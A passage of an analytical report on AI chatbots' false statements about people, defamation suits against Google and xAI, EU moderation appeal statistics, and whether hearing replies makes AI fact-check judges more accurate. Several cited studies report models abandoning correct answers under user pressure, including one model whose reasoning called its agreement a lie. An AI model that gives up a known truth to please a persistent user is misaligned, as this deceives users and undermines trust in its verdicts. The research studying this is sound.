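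**Wolf River v. Google.** Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. Customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed, and the company says none of the pages Google cited mentioned one. According to the company's complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer withdrew from a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025 even though the chief executive had assured the customer that the report was false.

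The company puts its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. It is probably a private figure, so it would have to prove only negligence, as UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) explains. In Futurism's *Pants on Fire*, Google says that it "acted quickly to fix" the problem once it found out. If that is true, it may limit what Google owes for later cancellations. For customers who had already left, a court would have to decide whether Google had taken reasonable care before anyone complained. No court had decided this by January 2026, when a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

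**Starbuck and Keene.** Two newer cases show how notice can help a public figure. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was inventing things about him, and an employee wrote to him the same day. She later told him she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. He or his lawyers then sent letters, which Google's legal department received on or after 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements made between 14 August and 17 October that year, including false accusations of rape and an invented criminal record.

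Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit, relying on *Walters*. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused on 24 July. She noted that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence, whereas she had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. Walters had not shown that anyone at OpenAI knew there was a problem, but Starbuck says he told Google before it published any of the 22 statements and that Google did nothing. Refusing to correct a known error can support a finding of actual malice. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the particular people responsible for the output knew, and a letter in the legal department's files may not be enough.

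The ruling is a weak precedent in one respect. Starbuck also relies on statements by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. Adams held that she could not rule this out so early in the case. But the letters are much better evidence than these statements, because language models routinely make up details about their own workings, and a model that invents a criminal record can presumably also invent a user count.

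James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit proceed in September 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed a new version on 14 October. He says he first complained in May 2025 and received a private apology, but that in June 2026 an Overview again said he was serving life without parole. He says others that summer and autumn called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former drug "kingpin", which he also denies. The allegations are unproven, but they illustrate a practical problem with giving notice to an AI company. While a newspaper that accepts a complaint can delete the sentence, Google has to stop its system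 from producing the same falsehood in new words and decide whether a description such as "kingpin" counts as the same falsehood.

### The German cases

German courts have given claimants a faster remedy. Campact, a campaigning organisation, objected when Grok's account on X stated that Campact received government money. In a preliminary order of 23 September, Hamburg's regional court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the court accepted the case because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Campact had to show that the statement was false and infringed its rights. It did not have to prove malice or negligence, because German law requires fault for damages but not for an order to stop. It also did not have to show that xAI had ignored a complaint, because the courts normally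 presume that someone who has published an unlawful statement may publish it again.

In May 2026 a Munich court explained why notice should matter so little. Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The companies sent Google a formal legal warning, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google had meanwhile directed them to an online form and, after they filled it in, asked for more information.

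Search engines in Germany have traditionally had to act only after someone reports an unlawful result. In LG München I (2026), the court held that this protection did not cover Google's AI Overviews and that Google was directly liable for them because they were its own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the reasons: the summaries used their own words, they made claims that appeared in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have had no remedy. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for DW that the judges rejected this argument and that Google said it would appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the theory of liability unusual, though it finds the falsehood itself ordinary.

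If higher courts accept that theory, a company can't avoid such an order by setting up a complaints form and waiting for people to use it. It will have to catch false statements about people before they appear, and sometimes the cheapest check will be to ask the person concerned. But such an order protects only people about whom the AI has made false statements, so it probably would not have helped Aymeric Caron.

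## How many verdicts prove wrong on a second look

Cases like Pete Hegseth's letter may be too rare to justify a hearing for everyone. Most of the evidence on how rare they are comes from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act makes platforms report how often they change a decision after a complaint.

### What the European totals count

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a 30% reversal rate for 165 million appeals in the EU over two years. The decisions include removing posts, suspending accounts and reducing someone's reach without telling them. The total combines nudity, hate speech, scams and misinformation, with no separate rate for any of them.

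The European Commission also reports that outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users can go to these bodies without first complaining to the platform, so the 52% does not measure the share of rejected appeals that should have succeeded.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' filings for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. The almost fivefold gap between TikTok and YouTube is probably not entirely due to more reliable first decisions at YouTube. The companies define complaints differently, and YouTube may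 get more complaints with little merit or be less willing to reverse its decisions.

TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the same six months is more useful here because it counts misinformation separately. TikTok removed 218,163 videos in the EU under its misinformation policy. Users appealed 62,111 of these removals, and TikTok reversed 45,307 (72.9%). The reversal rate ranged from 56.5% in Romania to 89.7% in Latvia. Under a separate policy on edited and AI-generated media, 87.6% of 37,409 appeals succeeded.

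These are very high rates, and more than a quarter of the people affected appealed. Even if every removal that nobody appealed was correct, TikTok still reversed the equivalent of about a fifth of its misinformation removals. (The match is rough, because users have 180 days to appeal and some appeals will concern earlier removals.)

Mobile Marketing Reads' article *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content removals* quotes a much more favorable figure from TikTok, that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in this period proved accurate. The two figures could both be right, because the 97.6% covers automated decisions of every kind, appealed or not. TikTok says its software removes a video on its own only when the violation is clear-cut, as with nudity, and sends less obvious cases to human moderators. For misinformation, language models can pick out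 the claims in a video for those moderators to assess, so the reversed decisions came from software and people working together. Professional fact-checkers had little involvement in them, since only 1,589 of the 218,163 removals followed a fact-checker's assessment.

A restored video may still be false. TikTok's rules target *harmful* misinformation, so a reviewer could restore a false video because it seems harmless.

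### Decisions made without seeing the post

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside dispute bodies, began with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. It charges users nothing and bills the platform for each dispute it decides. More than three-quarters of its 1,565 decisions went against the platform, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025.

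Most of those wins were defaults. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre can find for the user without seeing it. Defaults made up 52% of all its decisions. In the rest, the centre looked at the content and split almost evenly, overturning the platform's decision in 25% of the total and upholding it in 23%.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The two periods overlap by five months, so their totals can't be added together. The later figures come out very differently depending on which decisions one counts:

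| Decisions, April 2025 to March 2026 | Platform overturned | Platform upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, including defaults | 9,092 (88%) | 1,193 (12%) |
| Decisions made after seeing the content | 1,714 (59%) | 1,193 (41%) |
| Complaints that a platform left misinformation up | 96 (31%) | 214 (69%) |
| Appeals against removal for misinformation | 0 | 12 |

Default decisions, which don't establish whether the platform was right, are most common for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but it got the content it needed to judge the case in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about a third of those.

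Other bodies' figures have the same weakness. At User Rights in Berlin, 84.4% of concluded cases went against the platform, but Eder and colleagues found a rate of 72.1% among cases that received a substantive legal review. The rate for outside bodies also appeared to rise during 2025, from 52% in the first half of the year, according to the Commission, to 85.5% in the second, which Maynard calculates from 7,770 decisions. The two figures cover different sets of platforms, but much of the rise probably comes from defaults for missing files, which Appeals Centre Europe started issuing in August, rather than from worse decisions by platforms.

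### The few cases about misinformation

The cases in the table's last two rows are the closest the centre comes to reviewing verdicts on truth, and they involve opposite complaints. In the 310 cases about misinformation left up, someone wanted another person's post removed and the platform had refused. For example, International Media Support, a media development organisation, complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about Russian missile attacks. The centre agreed that the video broke TikTok's rules, but TikTok had still not removed it by mid-April.

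The centre sided with the platform in 69% of these disputes, but in only 30% of those over posts reported as hate speech. Misinformation also had the lowest overturn rate of the policy areas ranked in the earlier report.

The centre reviewed only 12 cases in which a speaker wanted a post restored after a platform removed it as misinformation, and it appears to have upheld the platform in all of them. TikTok reversed nearly three-quarters of the removals it reviewed itself. This may be because platforms correct the plain mistakes themselves and leave weaker cases for the centre. But 12 cases are far too few to show that, and the centre never saw the post in about two-thirds of all its decisions on removed content. The centre also judges whether a platform followed its own policies, which is different from whether the speaker was right.

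### What a reversal rate leaves out

Suppose a platform issues 1,000 verdicts. People appeal 50 of them and the platform reverses 15. The reversal rate is 30%, the same as the EU's, but that says little about the other 950. If the appeals were all decided correctly, the share of all verdicts that were wrong is:

(share appealed × reversal rate) + (share not appealed × error rate among those)

That comes to 1.5% plus 95% of the unknown error rate among the 950 unappealed decisions. If none of those were wrong, the platform was wrong 1.5% of the time. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was wrong 30% of the time. For TikTok's misinformation removals, the first part of the sum is about 21%, because so many people appealed and so many of them won. Any errors among the unappealed removals would add to that.

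The reversal rate can also be misleading because it can fall while the platform corrects more verdicts. Suppose 50 people appeal and 15 win, a rate of 30%. The platform then adds a one-tap appeal button, after which 200 people appeal and 30 win. The rate has fallen to 15%, although the platform is correcting twice as many verdicts.

Success rates depend heavily on who appeals. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 left-up cases the centre reviewed, and won 68% of those they brought. The Slovak group digiQ won 84%. These groups know the rules and choose their examples carefully, so we should not expect the same success rate from a random sample of posts. Speakers who appeal are also atypical, for the reasons Douek gives. Someone who posted a fake on purpose might give up at once, or might appeal every time because appealing is free.

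The second decision may also be no better than the first. A platform may restore a post because that is the easiest way to end a dispute, particularly if the user could otherwise take it to an outside body at the platform's expense. Or the second reviewer may be wrong. If a speaker wins with a forged document, the reversal is still counted as a corrected error.

Even a genuine correction doesn't show that hearing the speaker helped. When a TikTok user chooses "disagree" on a notice, a moderator looks at the video again and may see what the first review missed without reading a word from the user. In that case the second look corrected the mistake, and TikTok could have avoided the error by checking more carefully the first time.

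### Checking Grok against fact-checkers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing which verdicts to examine and having people check them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, did this with answers that Grok and Perplexity gave on X between February and September 2025. On a first sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version used 188 posts and three hired professionals. Wack and Warren report that in this version Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

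Grok may have been right on some of the other 42%, since on the larger sample it disagreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would have. In a simple model, every claim is either true or false, each fact-checker is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². To match the fact-checkers' 59.3% agreement with each other, p must be about 0.72. An AI that never made a mistake would then agree with a given fact-checker only 72% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% agreement would mean it was right about 68% of the time.

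These figures don't measure anyone's real accuracy, because different checkers often make the same mistakes and some ratings fall between true and false. The in-between ratings matter a lot. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had checked, while one said true and the other false on only 13.6%. They differed less sharply on the remaining third.

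The fact-checkers' disagreement is also a good reason not to read a reversal as proof of an error. If a platform sent each verdict on posts like these to a second fact-checker of equal skill and always adopted the second opinion, it would change about 41% of its verdicts without becoming more accurate. Platforms in the EU reversed a smaller share of appealed decisions, 30%, though most of those decisions concerned other rules and may have been easier to judge.

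Tests that treat one organisation's rating as the truth have the same problem. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which 15 models predicted which of six labels the American fact-checker PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Picking a neighbouring label counts as an error, though another fact-checker might have picked it too.

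Since February 2026 the British charity Full Fact has been asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before it publishes its own articles on them, so the models can't copy its answers. The models made multiple factual errors. They said pictures and footage from elsewhere were from Iran or Israel, and one said a fake council poster was official. In several cases the models accepted something false, which speakers have little reason to appeal, so even the best statistics on appeals would miss these errors.

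### When experts disagree about "false"

The same uncertainty about what counts as an error arises with newer models. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions about political news. In part of the test, both experts and an AI judge decide whether individual claims from the answers are true. The judge is built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and has access to the web. The experts were specialists with fact-checking experience and followed written guidelines.

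They still agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts who judged whether answers were politically neutral agreed more, scoring 0.72. Most of the disagreement about facts was over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could accept the same evidence about what governments have said and still disagree on whether it amounts to "most".

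The AI judge was stricter than the experts. It was reliable when it confirmed a claim and less so when it called one false. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted. In 60% of them, they found that the judge was right or that the claim was ambiguous. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. Wilde and colleagues consider roughly 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts correct or defensible, including those the experts had agreed with from the start.

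That is better than the first comparison suggested, but "defensible" is a generous standard. The guidelines told experts to reserve "false" for claims that the evidence clearly contradicts, and to mark ambiguous ones "true". By that rule, rejecting an ambiguous claim is a mistake even if the rejection is defensible. Roughly 15% of the judge's "false" verdicts failed even the looser standard. The review covered only claims the judge had rejected, so it couldn't find false claims that both the judge and the experts had accepted.

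A speaker can dispute a verdict of "false" by offering evidence or by asking for a more lenient standard. The photographer Evan Vucci could settle a dispute over his photograph of Trump by producing the original, and a verdict left unchanged after that would be plainly wrong. Someone who wrote "all restrictions" could only argue that readers would understand the phrase loosely, and a fair reviewer could reject that argument. A fact-checker can prevent many disputes of the second kind by publishing "mostly right, but some restrictions remain" instead of just "false".

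One model's confidence is a poor reason to refuse a second look at its verdict, though confidence shared by a whole panel of models carries some weight. In August 2026, the company Lenz studied leading models' answers on the same claims. It found that the models reported high confidence in most of their answers, but that this did not make them disagree less often. Agreement was much more common, however, on claims where every model was confident.

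### The figures nobody publishes

None of these European reports gives the share of fact-check ratings that change on appeal. TikTok reports that fact-checkers reviewed 13,072 videos in the EU in late 2025. It also reports the number of appeals, but not how many involved a fact-checked video. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about warning screens and demotions, the usual consequences of a fact-check, only in March 2026. That was the last month its report covers, so its figures contain almost nothing about such disputes.

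Reversal rates miss some wrong verdicts, because chatbots have no appeals to count and Community Notes can be corrected outside any procedure. For example, none includes the case of the AI note writer Zesty Walnut Grackle, which wrongly disputed a video of a protest. Columbia Journalism Review found that the note writer later admitted the error, posting a screenshot of its note and confirming that the video was from 2025.

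Platforms could fill most of the gap from records they probably already keep of how many speakers received notice of a verdict, how many appealed, how many sent new evidence, and how many verdicts changed because of it. Checking a random sample of verdicts that nobody appealed would supply the unknown number in the sum above. The record of new evidence matters most for deciding who is owed a hearing. If moderators restored most of TikTok's 45,307 videos after only watching them again, TikTok needs better first reviews. But a more careful first review would have missed many of the same errors if moderators restored the videos because users explained a joke or produced an original recording.

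## Whether hearing a reply makes an AI judge more accurate

A speaker who replies to an AI verdict may supply evidence the software lacked, or point out that it misread the evidence it had. The reply may also lead the software to reverse a correct verdict. Hearing replies improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

### Why interested parties are worth hearing

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when a decision-maker can depend on people who only want to win. In its theory, the parties know the facts and the decision-maker can check whatever they report, so they can hold evidence back but can't invent it. If the decision-maker is about to reach a wrong conclusion, somebody stands to lose by it and will produce the proof, as Pete Hegseth did with his West Point acceptance letter. The decision-maker needs no knowledge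 of the subject as long as everyone with something to lose is heard.

The theory also implies that if an honest speaker could easily prove a claim, the decision-maker can take a failure to prove it as a sign that the claim is false. That inference is unreliable on social media, where many people never see the request for proof or don't have the original picture.

The guarantee depends on lying being difficult. Vaccari (2023) points out that people can often misreport with reasonable effort because nobody can fully verify what they say, and a speaker with an image generator can now fake a letter very easily. Disclosing verifiable evidence can also take effort. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when it does, each informant may disclose less because others are disclosing more. A decision-maker can then be worse off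 with more informants, or even with better information of its own. For example, a speaker who expects the software to find the original photograph may not bother to send it.

### What partisans do to the evidence

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested how people behave when they have a side to defend. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a case about whether a man acted in self-defence when he stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend had knocked him down. The students spent points on buying facts, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half of them represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half were told to help the judge decide fairly and accurately. The experimenters set the share of favourable facts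 each student found at a quarter, half or three-quarters.

The partisans searched harder only when the facts were against them, buying about 26 facts on average compared with about 20 for the neutral students. They also passed along almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral students passed along roughly the mix they had found.

Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers together:

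| Pair of lawyers | Favourable share of the facts found | Favourable share the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 25% | about 25% |
| Two neutrals | 50% | about 50% |
| A partisan and a neutral | 25% | about 33% |
| A partisan and a neutral | 50% | 60% |
| A partisan and a neutral | 75% | 88% |
| Two opposing partisans | 25% | about 36% |
| Two opposing partisans | 50% | about 50% |

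An AI fact-checker that searches neutrally and then hears the speaker resembles the experiment's pair with one partisan. That pairing moved the evidence roughly 10 points towards the partisan, whether or not the partisan had the better case. With two opposing partisans, the evidence moved only when one side was losing, and it moved in that side's favour.

The shift is useful if the first search happened to miss one side's evidence, as ProPublica's did, but it makes a weak case look stronger than it is if the first search was representative. We can't tell from the experiment which is more common, because nobody decided the case and there were no verdicts to check. The students also had only genuine facts to choose from, while most arguments on X are less honest.

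### How many errors come from missing evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence through an automated fact-checker to see where it got lost. They used 293 claims, of which 193 came from tests built on Wikipedia and 100 were real claims that fact-checkers had examined. For 228 of the claims, annotators had recorded the relevant evidence. The software first searched small collections that contained little else, and then searched either the whole of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages. These were its errors on the 228 claims:

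| Where the recorded evidence was | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but dropped before the model judged the claim | 2 | 3 |
| In front of the model, which still got the verdict wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With the full collections, the evidence was incomplete in 68 of the 90 errors. The 37 in the first row, all about real-world claims, look like the best candidates for a hearing, since no search of those archives could have found the missing pages. A link from the speaker might also help with the 28 where the search missed evidence, because longer searching did not help. A version of the software that planned its own searches used about eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of one, yet it gave the model the complete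 evidence less often.

But speakers supply only evidence that helps them, and most of the missing evidence here would probably have hurt them. When the software searched the web archives, it gave 64 wrong verdicts on the 100 real-world claims. Fact-checkers had found 46 of those claims false and only 7 true. The people who made the 46 false claims would have had no reason to send in the missing pages. Replies may help more on X, where Grok judged about half of the doubted posts in Wack and Warren's sample to be true.

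Pages missing from the archive may not have caused all of these errors either. When the software had to search for evidence itself, its accuracy fell from 67% to 33% on real-world claims whose cited pages were all in the archive. It fell less, from 63% to 38%, on claims with a page missing. These results all come from one small model with nine billion parameters, so a leading chatbot would presumably make fewer mistakes when given the evidence.

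The small model made 56 of these errors in the first test, and they suggest another use for a reply. In 33 cases, the software answered "not enough information" although it had the complete evidence and the annotators had reached a definite verdict. Sometimes the model did not take a simple step, such as dividing two published counts to check a percentage. In 18 of the 33 cases, the model reached a definite verdict, but the program's checking rules cancelled it. The word "states" in a claim about Nigerian state revenue, for example, triggered a rule meant for claims about what somebody said. Anyone who saw the grounds for these decisions could have pointed out the mistakes without new evidence.

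### When the reply is only an argument

A language model that is invited to consider arguments may accept bad ones. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much this depends on the way the argument is presented to the model. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, logic and medicine, then took the cases where two models disagreed and challenged one with the other's answer and reasoning. The challenged model's original answer was right in about half of these cases, and the challenger's was right in the rest.

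The challenge came in two main forms. One was a follow-up message in the same conversation, as if the user had replied. In the other, the model saw the question again with both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. The arguments were identical, but GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% of its right answers after a follow-up and only 13.4% when comparing the answers side by side. It also gave up more of its wrong answers after a follow-up (49.0% compared with 39.7%). All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini yielded more often to the follow-up than in the side-by-side comparison.

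Confident assertions changed the models' answers more often than reasons did. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", the models switched 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% when the message included full reasoning. The bare assertion led them to give up three-quarters of their right answers. People who argue with Grok in a thread are using this same format.

One possible reason is that a model in a conversation tends to give answers that please the user. Another is that it has already given an answer, though that should make it less likely to change its verdict. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, a judge who leads the questioning at trial reads a file beforehand and so begins with some idea of the case. Lawyers might worry that such a judge will cling to first impressions, but the chatbots in this experiment gave up their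 first answers too easily.

### When a hearing corrects more than it corrupts

A change of verdict is corrective if it moves towards the right answer and corrupting if it moves away. Suppose speakers contest N verdicts, and a share w of these are wrong. The AI judge gives up a wrong verdict with probability i and a right one with probability c. The hearing then corrects N × w × i verdicts and corrupts N × (1 − w) × c. It produces a net gain when

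w × i > (1 − w) × c

which rearranges to

w > c / (c + i)

So hearing replies makes the judge more accurate only if the share of contested verdicts that are wrong exceeds a threshold, which depends on how well the judge tells good replies from bad ones. The threshold is 50% for a judge that gives up right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, and zero for one that never gives up a right verdict. Giving up fewer verdicts overall doesn't necessarily lower the threshold, because halving both c and i doesn't change it.

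These are the results for GPT-4.1, using Kim and Khashabi's rates. The last column assumes that 30 of every 100 contested verdicts are wrong.

| How the challenge reached GPT-4.1 | Right answers given up (c) | Wrong answers given up (i) | Threshold | Net change per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 23.5% | 49.0% | 32% | −1.8 |
| Follow-up: "The answer should be C" | 46.6% | 82.1% | 36% | −8.0 |
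| Follow-up: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 10.2% | 33.1% | 24% | +2.8 |
| Both answers side by side | 13.4% | 39.7% | 25% | +2.5 |

With a reasoned follow-up, the hearing corrects about 15 wrong verdicts but overturns about 16 right ones, making the judge slightly less accurate. With the side-by-side format, it corrects about 12 and wrongly overturns about 9. Reversal rates are only a rough guide to w, but the EU's overall rate of 30% would fall between the two thresholds, and the 73% rate for TikTok's misinformation removals would be far above both.

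In the third row, a polite doubt with no reasons helped GPT-4.1 as much as seeing both arguments, which suggests that some of the gain came from prompting the model to reconsider, not from the content of the reply. Other models reacted very differently, and Llama 3.3 dropped 89% of its right answers after the same polite doubt. Across the eight models, the threshold ranged from 30% to 47% for a reasoned follow-up and from 25% to 43% for side-by-side presentation.

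The calculation assumes that all contested verdicts are equally hard, and that people with a bad case argue as well as the models in the experiment did when they were mistaken. Real liars may be better at arguing, or at least more determined. The rates come from multiple-choice questions, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. The models also date from 2025, so the numbers are an example of the method rather than a forecast for a current system.

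It also weights every error equally. If clearing a false claim does twice as much harm as condemning a true one, the threshold becomes 2c / (2c + i). For GPT-4.1 side by side, that raises it from 25% to 40%. If condemning a true claim is twice as harmful, the threshold falls to 14%. A platform that has cut off somebody's income might reasonably use the lower figure, while one deciding whether to restore a post about a dangerous medicine might use the higher.

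The most important assumption is that real speakers would have no more evidence than the challengers in this experiment, who had read the same question as the model and offered only a different line of reasoning. A real speaker may have more, such as a photograph's original file. A reply with such evidence should raise i much more than c, because people with a true claim are more likely to have something that proves it.

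### Judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on work closer to content moderation, such as deciding whether a message was toxic or an answer unsafe. After each verdict, the researchers spent up to ten turns arguing for the opposite one. They used four kinds of scripted pressure: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to an expert, and an invented claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict. In another version, a second language model read the judge's answers and adapted its arguments to them.

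The models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under the scripted pressure and 62% to 91% under the adaptive persuader. Where a correct answer existed, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure made the verdict worse, as did 70% of those under the persuader. The paper gives automated moderation appeals as an example of where this could matter. In an appeal, the counterargument would come from the affected person or an AI acting for them.

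These figures probably overstate the risk in ordinary appeals. The researchers deliberately chose items on which models were likely to be uncertain. When they repeated one of the safety tests on an unfiltered sample, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was as effective as before. They also didn't compare the models with human moderators, who may well give way under the same pressure. Most importantly, pressure such as an invented panel of reviewers gives a judge no good reason to change its verdict, so it is hardly surprising that the changes were mostly for the worse.

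The results also fit with Kim and Khashabi's finding that models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. A judge that starts with 70 right verdicts out of 100 might give up 20% of those and 30% of its 30 wrong ones. It would then corrupt 14 verdicts and correct 9. Although it has some ability to tell good challenges from bad, 61% of its changes would turn a right verdict wrong, because it started with many more right verdicts than wrong ones. This is a reason to hear replies only to contested verdicts, as in an appeal, as long as speakers with a good case are more likely to contest.

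Appeals also differ from the researchers' tests because speakers challenge only verdicts against them, while the researchers challenged every verdict, including those that cleared the message. This could matter a lot, because the models moved more often towards the stricter verdict when they had to answer yes or no, and more often towards the lenient one when they used a five-point scale. A platform would need to test its own judge with the kind of appeal its users send.

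Newer models still give in if a user argues long enough. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who is sincerely and stubbornly mistaken, and let it argue with four commercial chatbots for up to 25 turns. On questions containing a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed the falsehood in 25% of conversations within 5 turns and in 65% within 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 51% to 97%. These totals include a few cases in which the chatbot didn't know the right answer to begin with.

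In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and kept to that answer for several turns, but agreed with the user on the twelfth. Its written reasoning at that point described agreeing as a lie. Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they could examine in which a chatbot gave in. The model had the correct facts, so giving it more would not have prevented the error. The chatbots were acting as conversational assistants, not judges, but the result is a strong argument against allowing a speaker unlimited replies.

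### Two advocates compared with one

Researchers who work on supervising advanced AI have studied a more formal kind of hearing, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person or a weaker model decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each side. In a comparison condition, it argued for only one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it.

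The human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after a debate in which the same model argued both sides. They started below chance partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. With a single advocate, they went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change, even though they could ask questions. A speaker whose reply nobody answers is in the same position as the single advocate.

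The earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, a topic much more familiar to fact-checkers. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points among sceptics, who most needed correcting.

The results for AI judges are less encouraging. When Carro and colleagues had models judge without a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, which could be due to chance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% with a single advocate, which probably was not. Three other commercial models showed no clear change. The small open model Gemma 3 4B did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5% with debate, about the accuracy of guessing. GPT-5.2's gain suggests that the stronger models released since might also benefit, but it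 is a single result that only just reached statistical significance.

A judge that is already right 85% of the time has few errors for a debate to correct and many right answers that a debate could overturn. The debaters also had no information that the judge lacked. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, and there debate did help. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. This suggests that a speaker's reply is more likely to help when it gives the judge new evidence than when it only argues.

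### Building the hearing

Applied to Aymeric Caron's dispute with Grok over the photograph of the girl in Gaza, these results suggest that the worst arrangement is the one X already offers, in which Caron or his supporters argue with Grok in the thread.

A better system would send the case to a new session, with no earlier conversation and no user to agree with. Kim and Khashabi recommend this to anyone trying to correct a chatbot. The new judge would see the photograph, Grok's reasons for placing it in Yemen and Caron's reply together before giving a verdict. Since the order of arguments can sway a model, the system should run the case in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates, and treat the verdict as unsettled if it changes with the order.

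Someone also has to argue for the original verdict. Otherwise the judge hears a neutral summary and a partisan reply, and the evidence is skewed towards the partisan, as it was with Lind's students. A second model could do this cheaply by searching for evidence for "Yemen" and answering Caron's points. Each side should get one reply, or two at most, given what happened to the chatbots in Tang's experiment after 10 or 20.

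The system should then ask Caron for something it can check, such as the photographer's file. Suppose this rule stops half of the speakers with a bad case, who have nothing to send, and one in ten of those with a good case. At GPT-4.1's side-by-side rates, with 30 wrong verdicts in 100, the hearing would correct about 11 verdicts and turn about 5 right ones wrong, raising the net gain from 2.5 verdicts to 6. The two shares are invented, but the result holds whenever the rule stops a clearly larger share of bad cases than of good ones. The rule would be wrong for a reply that points to a misreading, like the unfinished division in Pavlíček's test, because the evidence is already in the case file. For such a reply, the speaker should have to identify the passage or step that went wrong.

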